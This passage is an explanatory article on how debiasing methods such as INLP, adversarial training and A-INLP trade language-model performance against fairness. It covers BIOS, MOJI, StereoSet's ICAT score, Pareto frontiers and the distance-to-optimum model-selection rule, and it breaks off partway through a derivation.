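# Measuring the trade-off between performance and fairness in debiased language models

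## Performance, fairness and the curve that joins them

A text classifier can be accurate overall and still work much better for some groups of people than for others. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict a person's profession from a short online biography, after removing the opening sentence that states it. The simplest classifier, whose only input was which words occur in the text, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so a recruiter who used such a tool to search for surgeons would see a smaller share of women than the profession has.

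A debiasing method changes a model's data, training, internal representations or outputs to reduce unequal treatment of this kind. The obvious method is to delete names and pronouns from the text. When De-Arteaga and colleagues did this, the gaps between men and women shrank and accuracy stayed roughly the same, but large gaps remained in some professions, and a second classifier could still predict gender correctly from a scrubbed biography about two times in three. Stronger methods change the model more deeply, and past some point they usually make it perform worse. Evaluating a debiased model therefore takes two numbers, one for performance (such as accuracy or a language-modelling score) and one for fairness, which is the main reason debiasing methods are hard to compare.

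The biographies have since become a standard test bed under the name BIOS. The original collection holds 397,340 of them, taken from a public archive of web pages, in 28 professions of very unequal size, with 118,400 professors but only 1,406 rappers. Gender labels come from the pronouns in the text, which forces everyone into one of two categories. The usual split puts 65% of the biographies in a training set, 10% in a development set for choosing among trained models, and 25% in a test set reserved for reporting results. Some later experiments add a second attribute, whether the person's home country is wealthy, and so compare four groups with much sparser data. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) lists 221 rappers in its four-group training set, of whom about 1%, or roughly two people, are women from less wealthy countries.

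### From a table of rates to one score

Definitions of group fairness compare some statistic of a model's predictions across groups, but people disagree about which statistic to use. Demographic parity, a common choice, requires that the model give the favourable answer equally often to each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that this permits a lender to accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as the percentages match. They also object that it rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the actual rate of the outcome differs between groups.

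Their alternative, equal opportunity, looks only at people who truly belong to the class in question. The true positive rate is the share of those people whom the model recognises, and equal opportunity holds when that rate is the same in every group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0,\, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1,\, Y=1)$$

Here $A$ is the group, $Y$ the true label and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction. For surgeons, the equal opportunity gap in the example above is 71 minus 54.5, or 16.5 percentage points. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates. A perfect classifier has no gap, but as Hardt and colleagues point out, neither does a useless model that gives everyone the same answer, so a fairness score means little without a performance score. For example, a model that called everyone in BIOS a professor would recognise all the professors and nobody else in every group,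 and its accuracy would be about 30%.

Each of the 28 professions has its own gap, and the 28 gaps have to be combined into one number for a plot. The basic method has two steps, illustrated here with a small table of invented true positive rates.

| Profession | Women | Men | Average | Mean gap from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Nurse | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

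First, within each profession, take each group's distance from the average rate and average those distances over the groups. For surgeons both groups lie 0.14 from the average; for nurses both lie 0.02 from it. Then combine the professions with a root mean square, that is, square the gaps, average the squares and take the root:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.14^2 + 0.02^2}{2}} = 0.10$$

The root mean square of the two gaps is 0.10, so the fairness score is 1 minus 0.10, or 0.90. The ordinary average of the gaps would have been 0.08. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) chose the root mean square in *What's in a Name?* because it gives more weight to large gaps, which they most wanted to reduce.

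Researchers aggregate gaps in many other ways, and even a small change in method can affect the fairness score. With two groups, some skip the average and use the difference between the groups, which is 0.28 for the surgeons and 0.04 for the nurses. The same table then gives a fairness score of 0.80.

### Removing the group from the representation

Two debiasing methods recur in this literature. Both modify the representation, the list of numbers a network computes from a text before its last layer turns them into a prediction. If those numbers contain no information about the person's gender, the last layer cannot use gender in its prediction.

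Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, does this with geometry. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, start from a network already trained for the main task and fit a linear classifier that predicts gender from its representations. For two genders such a classifier amounts to a single direction $w$ in the space: how far a text lies along $w$ decides the guess. If $w$ has length 1, multiplying every representation by

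$$P = I - ww^{T}$$

deletes the component along $w$ and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. The classifier is now useless. But gender usually leaves traces in many directions, so a fresh classifier trained on the projected data will often still beat chance. One then removes its direction too, and carries on until no linear classifier does better than guessing the larger group. Finally one retrains the last layer of the original network on what remains.

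In their BIOS experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues removed 300 directions from the representations of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. The root-mean-square gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. When they used plain word counts instead of BERT, the gap shrank from 0.203 to 0.124 and accuracy rose by about two points, so narrowing the gap does not always lower accuracy.

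INLP protects only against linear classifiers. In a companion test on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words dropped from 100% to 49.3% after INLP, but a small neural network still reached 85%. Hiding gender is also a different aim from equal opportunity, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the two only tend to go together.

A method's trade-off hyperparameter is the setting that controls how strongly it debiases. For INLP, it is the number of rounds. Each round can remove a dimension from the representation, and some of the lost information was useful for telling a surgeon from a physician. *Shielded Representations* (2023) adds that every projection shortens the vectors, so enough projections would reduce them to zero. The rounds may not all be necessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*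 (2022), one well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining space less.

Adversarial training builds the same aim into the training itself. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, attach a second network, the discriminator, which learns to predict the group from the representation. The two networks then train on opposed objectives:

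$$\min_{M}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathcal{X}(y,\hat{y}) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathcal{X}(g,\hat{g})$$

$\mathcal{X}$ is the prediction error (cross-entropy), $y$ the task label, $g$ the group, $M$ the main model and $D$ the discriminator. In practice, a "gradient reversal layer" sits between the main model's representation and the discriminator, and flips the sign of the error signals that flow backwards through it during training. The discriminator's weights improve at predicting the group, while the reversed signal pushes the main model towards representations that make the group harder to predict. The trade-off hyperparameter $\lambda$ is the weight on that push.

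In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) adversarially trained a model on tweets until its discriminator predicted the author's race with only 49% accuracy, no better than chance. They then froze the model and trained a new network of the same design on its representations. The new network reached 56% accuracy, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. They therefore advise against treating a discriminator's failure as proof that the information is gone. For equal opportunity, at least, one can measure the gap directly instead of relying on the discriminator.

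### What happens as the setting varies

Those tweets are the basis of MOJI, the other standard dataset. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built the corpus by using the demographics of the places people tweeted from to identify language that resembles African-American English. Elazar and Goldberg kept tweets with a high-confidence dialect label, used the emojis to label each tweet happy or sad, and then deleted the emojis. The task is to predict the sentiment, and the two groups are African-American English and Standard American English. Nobody in the data reported their own race, so the group label is a model's estimate, based partly on the words of the tweet.

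MOJI is useful because its training data is deliberately skewed. In the version used in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021), 40% of the training tweets are happy and in African-American English, 40% are sad and in Standard American English, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. A model can do well in training by treating dialect as a sign of mood. This shortcut fails on the test set because it has equal numbers of all four combinations.

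Han and colleagues varied $\lambda$ across several orders of magnitude on this data. As it rose from 0.01 to about 1, the gaps between the dialects narrowed and accuracy rose for both. Beyond roughly 16, the model became more biased again. They chose 0.8, where the adversarial model reached 74.3% accuracy with a true positive gap of 13 points, against 71.6% and 32 points for a model with no debiasing. They attribute the gain in accuracy to regularisation, in which the extra penalty discourages the model from fitting quirks of its training data. The balanced test set probably also contributes a lot, since giving up a shortcut does not reduce accuracy on data where the shortcut does not work.

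INLP behaved differently on tweets from the same source. In the most skewed setting that Ravfogel and colleagues tried, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy also fell from 0.84 to 0.67. Their round-by-round plot shows that accuracy barely moved over the first 180 rounds, while the gap improved greatly. They describe the number of rounds behind their headline figures as somewhat arbitrary, so the final gap and accuracy alone are a poor basis for judging the method.

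The remedy is to plot all the settings. Put performance on one axis and fairness on the other, and let every value of the trade-off hyperparameter contribute a point. Suppose five values of $\lambda$, starting from zero, give these invented models:

| Model | Accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| A (no debiasing) | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.93 |

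B is a better choice than C because it is both more accurate and fairer, and D beats E in the same way. One model dominates another when it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Removing every dominated model leaves the Pareto frontier, which here consists of A, B and D. Along the frontier, improving one measure always worsens the other. The undebiased model is not always on the frontier. In the MOJI sweep above, models with moderate values of $\lambda$ beat it on both measures.

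Models at the far end of the curve can be useless in practice. In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues report an INLP model on BIOS with a perfect fairness score and 29.8% accuracy. Professors make up 29.9% of their training data, so the model presumably labels everyone a professor.

### Comparing curves, and picking a point

If one method's frontier lies above another's everywhere, that method is better. Often the two frontiers cross. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) plotted INLP against FairSCL on BIOS in *fairlib*, a software library that runs many debiasing methods under the same conditions. FairSCL adds loss terms to training to reshape the representations. Among models with accuracy of at least 0.7, the best fairness was about 0.95 for INLP and 0.89 for FairSCL. Among models with fairness of at least 0.96, the best accuracy was about 0.49 for INLP and 0.53 for FairSCL. So INLP is the better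 choice for a user who needs a reasonably accurate classifier, and FairSCL for one who puts fairness above nearly everything. The plot doesn't show which is better overall, because that depends on how much each part of the range matters. The ranking can also change with the dataset. INLP was a reasonable choice on BIOS but clearly the worst of the methods plotted on MOJI.

A method has many curves, because it has other hyperparameters besides $\lambda$, which sets the strength of debiasing. In 2021, Han and colleagues mainly proposed using several discriminators and penalising them for relying on the same features. Their method adds the number of discriminators and the weight of the new penalty to the learning rates that any network needs. Varying $\lambda$ with all of these fixed gives one curve, and changing the number of discriminators before varying $\lambda$ again gives another. The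 distinction between $\lambda$ and the other hyperparameters is partly a convention, because the weight of the new penalty also affected both accuracy and the gaps, and too large a value made both worse.

Careless tuning of the other hyperparameters can make a good method look bad. When Shen and colleagues reran published methods, four of them, including INLP and ordinary adversarial training, did better than in their original papers, an improvement Shen and colleagues attribute to better tuning and model selection. A published curve therefore depends partly on how much effort went into getting good results from the method, and a newly proposed method tends to get more of that effort than the methods it is compared with.

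Choosing a method and choosing an operating point, the single model to report or deploy, are separate decisions that are easy to confuse. Methods should be compared by their curves, or at least by the parts of the curves that someone might care about. A hospital and a dating site could agree entirely about the curve in the table above and still reasonably choose B and D respectively. The operating point should be chosen on the development set, with the test set held back, because a model picked for its test score will look better than it is. Even then, the chosen model may do worse than expected, because a point on the frontier in one sample of people can fall behind it in the next.

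Published comparisons usually apply some rule to pick one point from each method's performance-fairness curve, then compare those points. A method with a good curve can therefore rank lower than it should because the rule selected a poor point.

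## GPT-2: language-modelling quality against stereotyping

Accuracy and the equal opportunity gap are calculated from correct labels, which a model that writes text does not have. They cannot be applied to it directly, so both axes of the plot need new measures. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) proposed a set of measures in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* and used them to draw an early trade-off curve for GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019.

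Liang and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins "The man performing surgery on a patient is a". GPT-2 may favour "doctor" as the next word because of "man", which is a stereotype, or because of "surgery", which makes "doctor" a reasonable guess. A good debiasing method removes the first association and keeps the second. To measure fairness, they swap the group word, here "man" for "woman", and check how much the model's output changes. To measure performance, they check whether the model still gives a high probability to the word that came next in the real text, and how much its predictions differ from those of the original GPT-2.

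They measure the effect of the swap at two levels. Local bias is the difference between the model's next-word predictions for the two versions of the context, computed as a divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Global bias is a difference between whole sentences. The model completes both versions, a separate classifier scores how favourably each sentence portrays the person, and the bias is the gap between the scores.

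### Mixing original and debiased predictions

GPT-2 turns the words so far, the context $c$, into a list of numbers $f(c)$. Every word $w$ in its vocabulary also has a list of numbers $e(w)$, and the better the two match, the more probable the word:

$$p^{*}(w \mid c) = \frac{\exp\left(e(w)^{T} f(c)\right)}{\sum_{v}\exp\left(e(v)^{T} f(c)\right)}$$

Liang and colleagues' method, A-INLP (autoregressive INLP), applies INLP's projection $P$ to the context at every step, replacing $f(c)$ with $P f(c)$. They built $P$ with 80 rounds of INLP for gender and 50 for religion. After those rounds, a classifier was right about a third of the time, which is chance for their three classes.

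Calling the resulting predictions $\hat{p}$, they then take a weighted average with the original ones:

$$p(w \mid c) = \alpha\,\hat{p}(w \mid c) + (1-\alpha)\,p^{*}(w \mid c)$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the trade-off hyperparameter. At 0 the model is the original GPT-2, and at 1 it is GPT-2 with plain INLP applied to every word.

Mixing is necessary because full INLP makes GPT-2's predictions worse. Many words fit a given context almost equally well, so a small change in $f(c)$ can reorder their probabilities. At $\alpha = 1$, Liang and colleagues saw rare and irrelevant words suddenly become likely while sensible ones became less likely. They also point out that their training texts for different groups differ in other ways too, so the projection removes some useful context along with the bias.

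A second version of A-INLP sets $\alpha$ afresh for each word. It takes the likely next words that are also on a list of bias-sensitive words, and averages their degree of bias $q(w)$, weighted by how probable each one is:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\sum_{w} p^{*}(w \mid c)\, q(w)}{\sum_{w} p^{*}(w \mid c)}$$

Suppose two sensitive words are among the candidates, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and biases of 0.8 and 0.4. Then $\alpha_t$ is (0.24 + 0.04) / 0.4, or 0.7. Because $\alpha_t$ is an average, it depends on how biased the sensitive words are and hardly on how many there are, although Liang and colleagues describe it as rising with their number. This version has no parameter to tune, so it contributes a single point to the plot.

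### The shape of the curves

For local bias, varying $\alpha$ produces a smooth curve from the original GPT-2, which has the best performance and the worst fairness, to INLP, which has the worst performance and the best fairness. In many of the plots, fairness improves steeply at first with little loss in performance.

Part of that shape follows from the mixing. The probability of the correct word is a weighted average of its original and debiased values, so it changes linearly with $\alpha$. The divergence between the two groups' predictions is never larger than the weighted average of its values at the two endpoints, and is usually smaller. A model at $\alpha = 0.5$ therefore loses half as much performance as INLP does and gets at least half of INLP's gain in fairness. With these two measures, the curve always lies on or above the straight line between its endpoints.

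The curves for global bias are jagged, which Liang and colleagues attribute to randomness in generation. The local measure compares probabilities directly, but the global one requires the model to sample words, and one different word early on can change the rest of the sentence. They found that once the method had changed the first sensitive word in a sentence, the remaining text showed much less bias even with no further debiasing. A small change in $\alpha$ can thus have a large effect on one sentence and none on the next, and they measured bias on only 100 contexts per group. A dip in a curve may therefore be noise, and choosing $\alpha$ from a single peak would be risky.

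The version that sets $\alpha$ automatically did best on the global measures. In completions about how much respect a person receives, A-INLP cut the gap between men and women in the share of negative portrayals from 0.160 to 0.003. For sentences about occupations, this gap fell less, from 0.084 to 0.034, and the gap in positive portrayals grew slightly, from 0.004 to 0.012.

### StereoSet and the ICAT score

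Liang and colleagues also tested their models on StereoSet, a benchmark that scores both performance and stereotyping and combines the scores into one number. For *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) paid American crowdworkers to write nearly 17,000 test items about 321 target terms, covering gender, profession, race and religion. In the version relevant here, each item is a sentence with a blank and three ways to fill it. For "Our housekeeper is a ...", the stereotypical filler is "Mexican", the anti-stereotypical one is "American", and the third is a word that makes no sense there. Five other workers then labelled each filler, and Nadeem and colleagues kept an item if at least three agreed with the writer.

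The language-modelling score (LM) is the percentage of cases in which the model finds a meaningful filler more probable than the meaningless one, and its ideal value is 100. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage in which it finds the stereotype more probable than the anti-stereotype. Its ideal value is 50, where the model leans neither way. Nadeem and colleagues compute both scores for each target term and then average over the terms. They combine the two in the idealized context association test score, or ICAT:

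$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LM} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

Liang and colleagues report an LM of 88.46 and an SS of 58.02 for GPT-2 on religion. ICAT is LM multiplied by the smaller of SS and 100 − SS, divided by 50, so GPT-2 scores 88.46 × 41.98 / 50 = 74.27.

A single score makes models easy to rank, but it also fixes how much performance a user should give up for fairness. When SS is above 50, small changes in the two scores cancel out in the ICAT if

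$$\frac{\Delta \text{LM}}{\Delta \text{SS}} = \frac{\text{LM}}{100-\text{SS}} = \frac{88.46}{41.98} \approx 2.1$$

At GPT-2's scores, lowering the stereotype score (SS) by one point counts as much as raising LM by about 2.1 points. The rate is lower for less biased models, falling to about 1.8 at an SS of 50 and the same LM.

Nadeem and colleagues did not argue for that rate. They chose a formula to meet three conditions: an ideal model scores 100, a fully biased one 0, and one that chooses at random 50. Squaring the fraction in the ICAT also meets these conditions, but it doubles the exchange rate to 4.2, which can reverse a ranking. In one of Liang and colleagues' settings, INLP lowered GPT-2's SS on religion by 2.11 points and its LM by 5.63, or 2.7 points of LM for each point of SS. The debiased model scores lower than the original on the ICAT (73.04 against 74.27) but higher on the squared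 version (64.4 against 62.4).

The relative weight ICAT gives to language modelling and fairness also affects comparisons that involve no debiasing. Across the three sizes of GPT-2 that Nadeem and colleagues tested, LM rose from 83.6 to 88.3 and SS from 56.4 to 60.1, so the larger models were better at language and more stereotyped. ICAT fell from 73.0 to 70.5, and the smallest model ranks first. Someone who needs fluent text and gives fairness less weight than ICAT does could reasonably prefer the largest.

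### When tuning matters more than the method

Liang and colleagues report two settings of INLP and A-INLP on religion. They differ in how long the projection was in training.

| Model | Training epochs | LM | SS | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | none | 88.46 | 58.02 | 74.27 |
| INLP | 30 | 82.83 | 55.91 | 73.04 |
| A-INLP | 30 | 89.13 | 54.57 | 80.97 |
| INLP | 15 | 86.64 | 50.16 | 86.36 |
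| A-INLP | 15 | 88.55 | 49.98 | 88.51 |

A-INLP beats INLP in both settings, by 7.93 points at 30 epochs and 2.15 at 15. But going from 30 epochs to 15 raises INLP's score by 13.32 points and A-INLP's by 7.54, so INLP at 15 epochs beats A-INLP at 30 by 5.39 points. Comparing a well-tuned INLP with a badly tuned A-INLP would therefore have favoured the older method. The headline improvement of 19% over GPT-2 is due at least as much to the number of epochs as to the mixing.

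The direction of the effect is also odd. In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues found that more rounds of projection improved fairness and worsened language modelling, as one would expect. Here the shorter training gave INLP better scores on both. The search they document for religion covers 40 to 90 rounds, so both settings in the table lie outside it unless "epochs" means something other than rounds.

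The number of epochs influences the scores so much that it should be chosen on held-out data. The paper mentions validation data for other hyperparameters, but describes no separate StereoSet items for choosing the number of epochs. The scores appear to come from StereoSet's development set, because the GPT-2 row is identical to the figures Nadeem and colleagues give for that set. They kept the test set hidden behind a public leaderboard, which may be why Liang and colleagues did not use it. The paper does at least report both settings, so readers can see how sensitive the result is.

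The development set is also very small. StereoSet has only 12 religion terms, and Nadeem and colleagues put a quarter of all target terms in the development set, so the scores in the table probably rest on about three of them. On the test set, which uses different terms, the same undebiased GPT-2 has an LM of 91.21, an SS of 63.26 and an ICAT of 67.02. This ICAT is 7.25 points lower than on the development set, a difference almost as large as A-INLP's best lead over INLP.

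The gender results, which are based on more terms, show much smaller changes. At best, A-INLP lowered the SS from 62.67 to 60.56, while the LM score fell from 93.28 to 91.68 and the ICAT score rose from 69.65 to 72.32.

### Scores below 50

To show many settings at once, Liang and colleagues plotted LM against 100 − SS, with higher values treated as better on both axes. This works as long as every model has an SS above 50. A model with an SS of 40 prefers anti-stereotypes as strongly as a model with an SS of 60 prefers stereotypes, but its fairness on the plot is 60, higher than the 50 of a perfectly balanced model. At equal LM scores, the balanced model would drop off the Pareto frontier. This is a real risk here because A-INLP's best setting already has an SS of 49.98.

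*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) re-tested five debiasing methods on GPT-2 and three other models. One of its benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs, uses pairs of nearly identical sentences and a stereotype score whose ideal is also 50. On the religion items, the SentenceDebias method moved GPT-2's score from 62.86 to 35.24. On an axis of 100 minus the score, fairness would rise from 37.14 to 64.76. But the score ended up further from 50, 14.76 points away instead of 12.86, and Meade and colleagues rightly count the result as a deterioration.

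The remedy is to plot how close the SS is to 50, for example as min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50, a factor already in the ICAT. This can still hide bias, because the SS is an average over terms and opposite leanings cancel. An ensemble of language models tested by Nadeem and colleagues had an SS of 66.0 on "Bible" and 46.6 on "Muslim". The average of the two is 56.3, which is closer to 50 than the score for "Bible".

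### What the re-test found

Meade and colleagues used StereoSet's test set and did not reproduce INLP's large gain on religion. GPT-2's SS there got slightly worse, rising from 63.26 to 63.95. On race it barely moved, and on gender it fell from 62.65 to 60.17. They ran only 10 rounds of INLP on GPT-2 because larger numbers were unstable, so their experiment differs in its INLP setting as well as its set of terms. They did not test A-INLP, but they point readers to it as an alternative for GPT-2.

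They also measured performance by perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. The table gives their gender results for GPT-2, with an ICAT calculated from their SS on the gender items and their LM on the whole test set.

| Method | SS | LM | ICAT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.65 | 91.01 | 68.0 | 30.2 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 64.02 | 90.36 | 65.0 | 35.3 |
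| Dropout | 63.35 | 90.40 | 66.3 | 37.4 |
| INLP | 60.17 | 91.62 | 73.0 | 42.5 |
| Self-Debias | 60.84 | 89.07 | 69.8 | 31.9 |
| SentenceDebias | 56.05 | 87.43 | 76.9 | 65.5 |

Counterfactual data augmentation trains the model further on text with swapped gender words, and the dropout method trains it further while randomly switching off more of the network. Both made GPT-2 slightly more stereotyped. SentenceDebias, which estimates the directions in the representation that carry gender and subtracts them, had the best ICAT score by a wide margin but more than doubled the perplexity.

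INLP shows the same conflict, with a higher LM score than the original model but 41% worse perplexity. The LM score is easy to do well on because a model only has to prefer a sensible word to a nonsensical one, and a badly damaged model can still do that. A curve with the LM score on the performance axis can therefore make strong debiasing look much less damaging to performance than it is.

Meade and colleagues judged Self-Debias the strongest method overall. It prompts the model with a statement that the following text is discriminatory, identifies which words become more likely, and makes those words less likely in the real output. On GPT-2 it lowered the SS by only 1.6 to 2.8 points, less than SentenceDebias, but the score fell for gender, race and religion, and perplexity hardly rose. Self-Debias would have ranked third on gender by ICAT.

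The trade-off almost vanished on a third measure of performance. After further training on a set of standard language-understanding tasks, the versions of GPT-2 that Meade and colleagues had debiased for gender averaged between 72.6 and 74.2, against 73.0 for the original. Self-Debias was not included because it leaves the model's internals unchanged. Meade and colleagues suggest that the extra training lets a model relearn whatever debiasing had removed, which leaves open whether the bias returns too.

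They are cautious about most of these differences. A model that chose at random would have an SS of 50, so a score can fall simply because the model has become worse at language. Scores also vary by chance between training runs. When they repeated two of the methods with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the SS reached half a point for GPT-2 and about two points for ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT.

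### Problems with the test items

All of these comparisons assume that an ideal model would have no preference between the stereotype and the anti-stereotype. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that this is sometimes wrong. One item is "The chef made ___ food", with "delicious" as the stereotype and "disgusting" as the anti-stereotype. A model that has learned what chefs do should prefer "delicious", but the SS penalises that preference. On items like this, the benchmark creates a trade-off between performance and fairness, because a model can improve its score only by getting worse at predicting text.

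Other items contain factual errors, such as the statement that everyone in Iraq is Muslim. All the writers lived in the United States, so the stereotypes are American. Liang and colleagues add that the sentences are too simple and similar to separate bias from legitimate context, a distinction their surgery example illustrates.

Meade and colleagues argue that StereoSet and similar tests may be unreliable, citing *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), in which Su Lin Blodgett and others list pitfalls in fairness benchmark datasets. They conclude that such benchmarks can reveal bias but cannot show its absence, so a model with an SS of 50 may still be biased. The benchmarks also give conflicting results. A third test in the survey, which compares how closely a model's representations associate gendered words with topics such as career and family, showed no statistically significant gender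 bias in the original GPT-2, although the model's SS on StereoSet's gender items is 62.65.

Human ratings provide a check that does not depend on the items. Liang and colleagues asked five annotators to rate the fairness of sentences about religious groups on a scale from 1 to 5. A-INLP averaged 4.00 and GPT-2 3.93, but A-INLP scored slightly lower for clarity and content. The gap in fairness ratings between groups narrowed more noticeably, from 0.74 to 0.59. Both changes favour A-INLP, but neither suggests that the bias has gone, whereas an SS of 49.98 might.

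Researchers still use StereoSet despite these objections. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) calls it a foundational work with a robust evaluation framework, and cites its finding that GPT-2 is biased towards stereotypes.

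## Choosing one model per method on the biography data

On StereoSet, the number of training epochs affected the scores more than the choice between INLP and A-INLP, but there were very few items for choosing that number. BIOS is better suited to studying model selection because every biography has a known profession, the development set contains tens of thousands of biographies, and the selected models can be evaluated on a separate test set. But each candidate model has separate scores for performance and fairness, and researchers disagree about how to use the two scores to choose a model.

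### The rules in use

Ordinary machine learning often keeps the model with the lowest loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) on the development set, or the one with the best performance, usually the highest accuracy. Both rules ignore fairness. When the candidates differ mainly in the strength of debiasing, the most accurate one is often the one with the weakest debiasing, so these rules can make a method appear to have almost no effect. Choosing the model with the best fairness score ignores performance, so it can select a model that is perfectly fair but useless for the task.

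Some researchers choose a model by eye, as Elazar and Goldberg did, and as Ravfogel and colleagues did when they chose the number of INLP rounds. They can look at a curve and stop just before accuracy starts to fall. But two people may stop at different points, and readers can't check whether the choice favoured one method over another.

Constrained selection sets a threshold on one measure and picks the best remaining model on the other. Han, Shen and colleagues, the team behind fairlib, write it in a general form:

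$$f^{*} = \arg\max_{f}\; q(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Perf}(f) > h_{\text{Perf}},\;\; \text{Fair}(f) > h_{\text{Fair}}$$

Here $f$ is a candidate model, the two $h$ values are the thresholds, and $q$ is whatever the user wants to maximise. Setting $q$ to fairness and requiring an accuracy above 0.7 gives the comparison of INLP and FairSCL described earlier. The rule suits someone who knows the minimum they can accept, but it excludes a model just below the threshold however good its other score is.

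The sixth rule needs no threshold. It picks the model with the smallest distance to the optimum, or DTO, which the next part explains.

Whichever rule researchers use to set $\lambda$, fairlib also uses it to choose among the copies of the model saved after each pass through the data. The choice of copy matters even without debiasing. Han and colleagues compare two undebiased BIOS models with identical settings and the same random seed, one trained for nine passes and the other for five. For paralegals, the five-pass model has smaller gaps between groups but recognises fewer paralegals in every group. For DJs, the nine-pass model is reasonably fair between richer and poorer countries but not between men and women, while the five-pass model has gaps on both.

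### Distance to the optimum

DTO treats performance and fairness as coordinates on a map and measures the straight line from a model to the utopia point. With the utopia point at (1, 1), the formula is

$$\text{DTO}(f) = \sqrt{(1-\text{Perf}(f))^2 + (1-\text{Fair}(f))^2}$$

and lower is better. On MOJI, fairlib's model with no debiasing has an accuracy of 72.30% and a fairness score of 61.19%. It falls short by 0.2770 and 0.3881, so its DTO is √(0.2770² + 0.3881²) = 0.4768, or 47.68 on the percentage scale that the fairlib team uses. DADV, the method with several discriminators that Han and colleagues proposed in 2021, reaches 75.55% and 90.40%. Its DTO is √(0.2445² + 0.0960²) = 0.2627, or 26.27.

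The table gives the fairlib team's full results on MOJI and its DTO scores on the two-group version of BIOS. The "gain" columns show how much each DTO fell from previously published results for the same method.

| Method | MOJI accuracy | MOJI fairness | MOJI DTO | Gain | BIOS DTO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 72.30 | 61.19 | 47.68 | 0.56 | 23.17 | 0.69 |
| BTEO | 75.39 | 87.75 | 27.49 | 6.25 | 18.73 | 4.04 |
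| ADV | 75.64 | 89.33 | 26.59 | 7.37 | 20.54 | 2.23 |
| DADV | 75.55 | 90.40 | 26.27 | 5.23 | 20.42 | 2.29 |
| ADADV | 75.02 | 90.87 | 26.60 | 0.00 | 21.19 | 0.00 |
| FairBatch | 75.06 | 90.55 | 26.67 | 1.99 | 20.63 | 0.51 |
| FairSCL | 75.73 | 87.82 | 27.15 | 0.73 | 23.86 | 1.01 |
| EO-CLA | 75.28 | 89.23 | 26.97 | 0.25 | 21.35 | 1.13 |
| INLP | 73.34 | 85.60 | 30.30 | 15.90 | 21.04 | 9.21 |

BTEO balances the groups within each class of the training data. ADV is ordinary adversarial training with one discriminator. ADADV is DADV with discriminators that also receive the correct class as an input. This suits equal opportunity, which compares groups within a class. FairBatch and EO-CLA both aim to even out errors between groups, FairBatch by changing the mix of examples in each training batch and EO-CLA by adjusting the loss.

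If one model is at least as good as another on both measures and better on one, it has a lower DTO, because neither shortfall in the formula grows and at least one shrinks. The model with the smallest DTO is therefore on the Pareto frontier. But a lower DTO isn't always a Pareto improvement, since it can come with a loss on one of the measures. Two quite different compromises can also have nearly the same DTO. On MOJI, ADV is more accurate than ADADV but less fair, and their DTOs are 26.59 and 26.60.

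Like the ICAT, DTO fixes how much performance a user should give up for fairness, and the rate changes along the way. Small changes cancel out when

$$\frac{\Delta \text{Fair}}{\Delta \text{Perf}} = -\frac{1-\text{Perf}}{1-\text{Fair}}$$

For the undebiased MOJI model, the right-hand side is −0.277/0.388, or about −0.7, so a point of accuracy is worth about 0.7 points of fairness. For DADV, it is worth about 2.5 points. DTO thus puts more weight on whichever measure is further from perfect. A user may want this weighting, but nobody chose these particular rates. Han and colleagues acknowledge that plain DTO assumes no preference for either measure.

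### Moving the utopia point and stretching the axes

A real classifier will never reach an accuracy of 100% on BIOS, so one could put the utopia point at the best performance that is actually attainable. Han and colleagues suggest the accuracy of the undebiased model, since most debiasing methods start from there. The change looks technical, but it can alter which model wins. These are the three frontier models from the invented example in the first section:

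| Model | Accuracy | Fairness | Distance to (1, 1) | Distance to (0.82, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.2343 | 0.1500 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.2147 | 0.1005 |
| D | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.2668 | 0.1000 |

Model B ranks first by a wide margin when the utopia point is (1, 1). If the target accuracy is instead that of model A, D ranks narrowly first, although it is seven points less accurate than B. If the target fairness were also lowered from 1 to 0.94, the best on the list, B would rank first again.

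Han and colleagues prove the direction of the effect. Suppose a model falls short of the old utopia point by $a$ in performance and $c$ in fairness, and the utopia point then moves up by $b$ in performance. The new squared distance is

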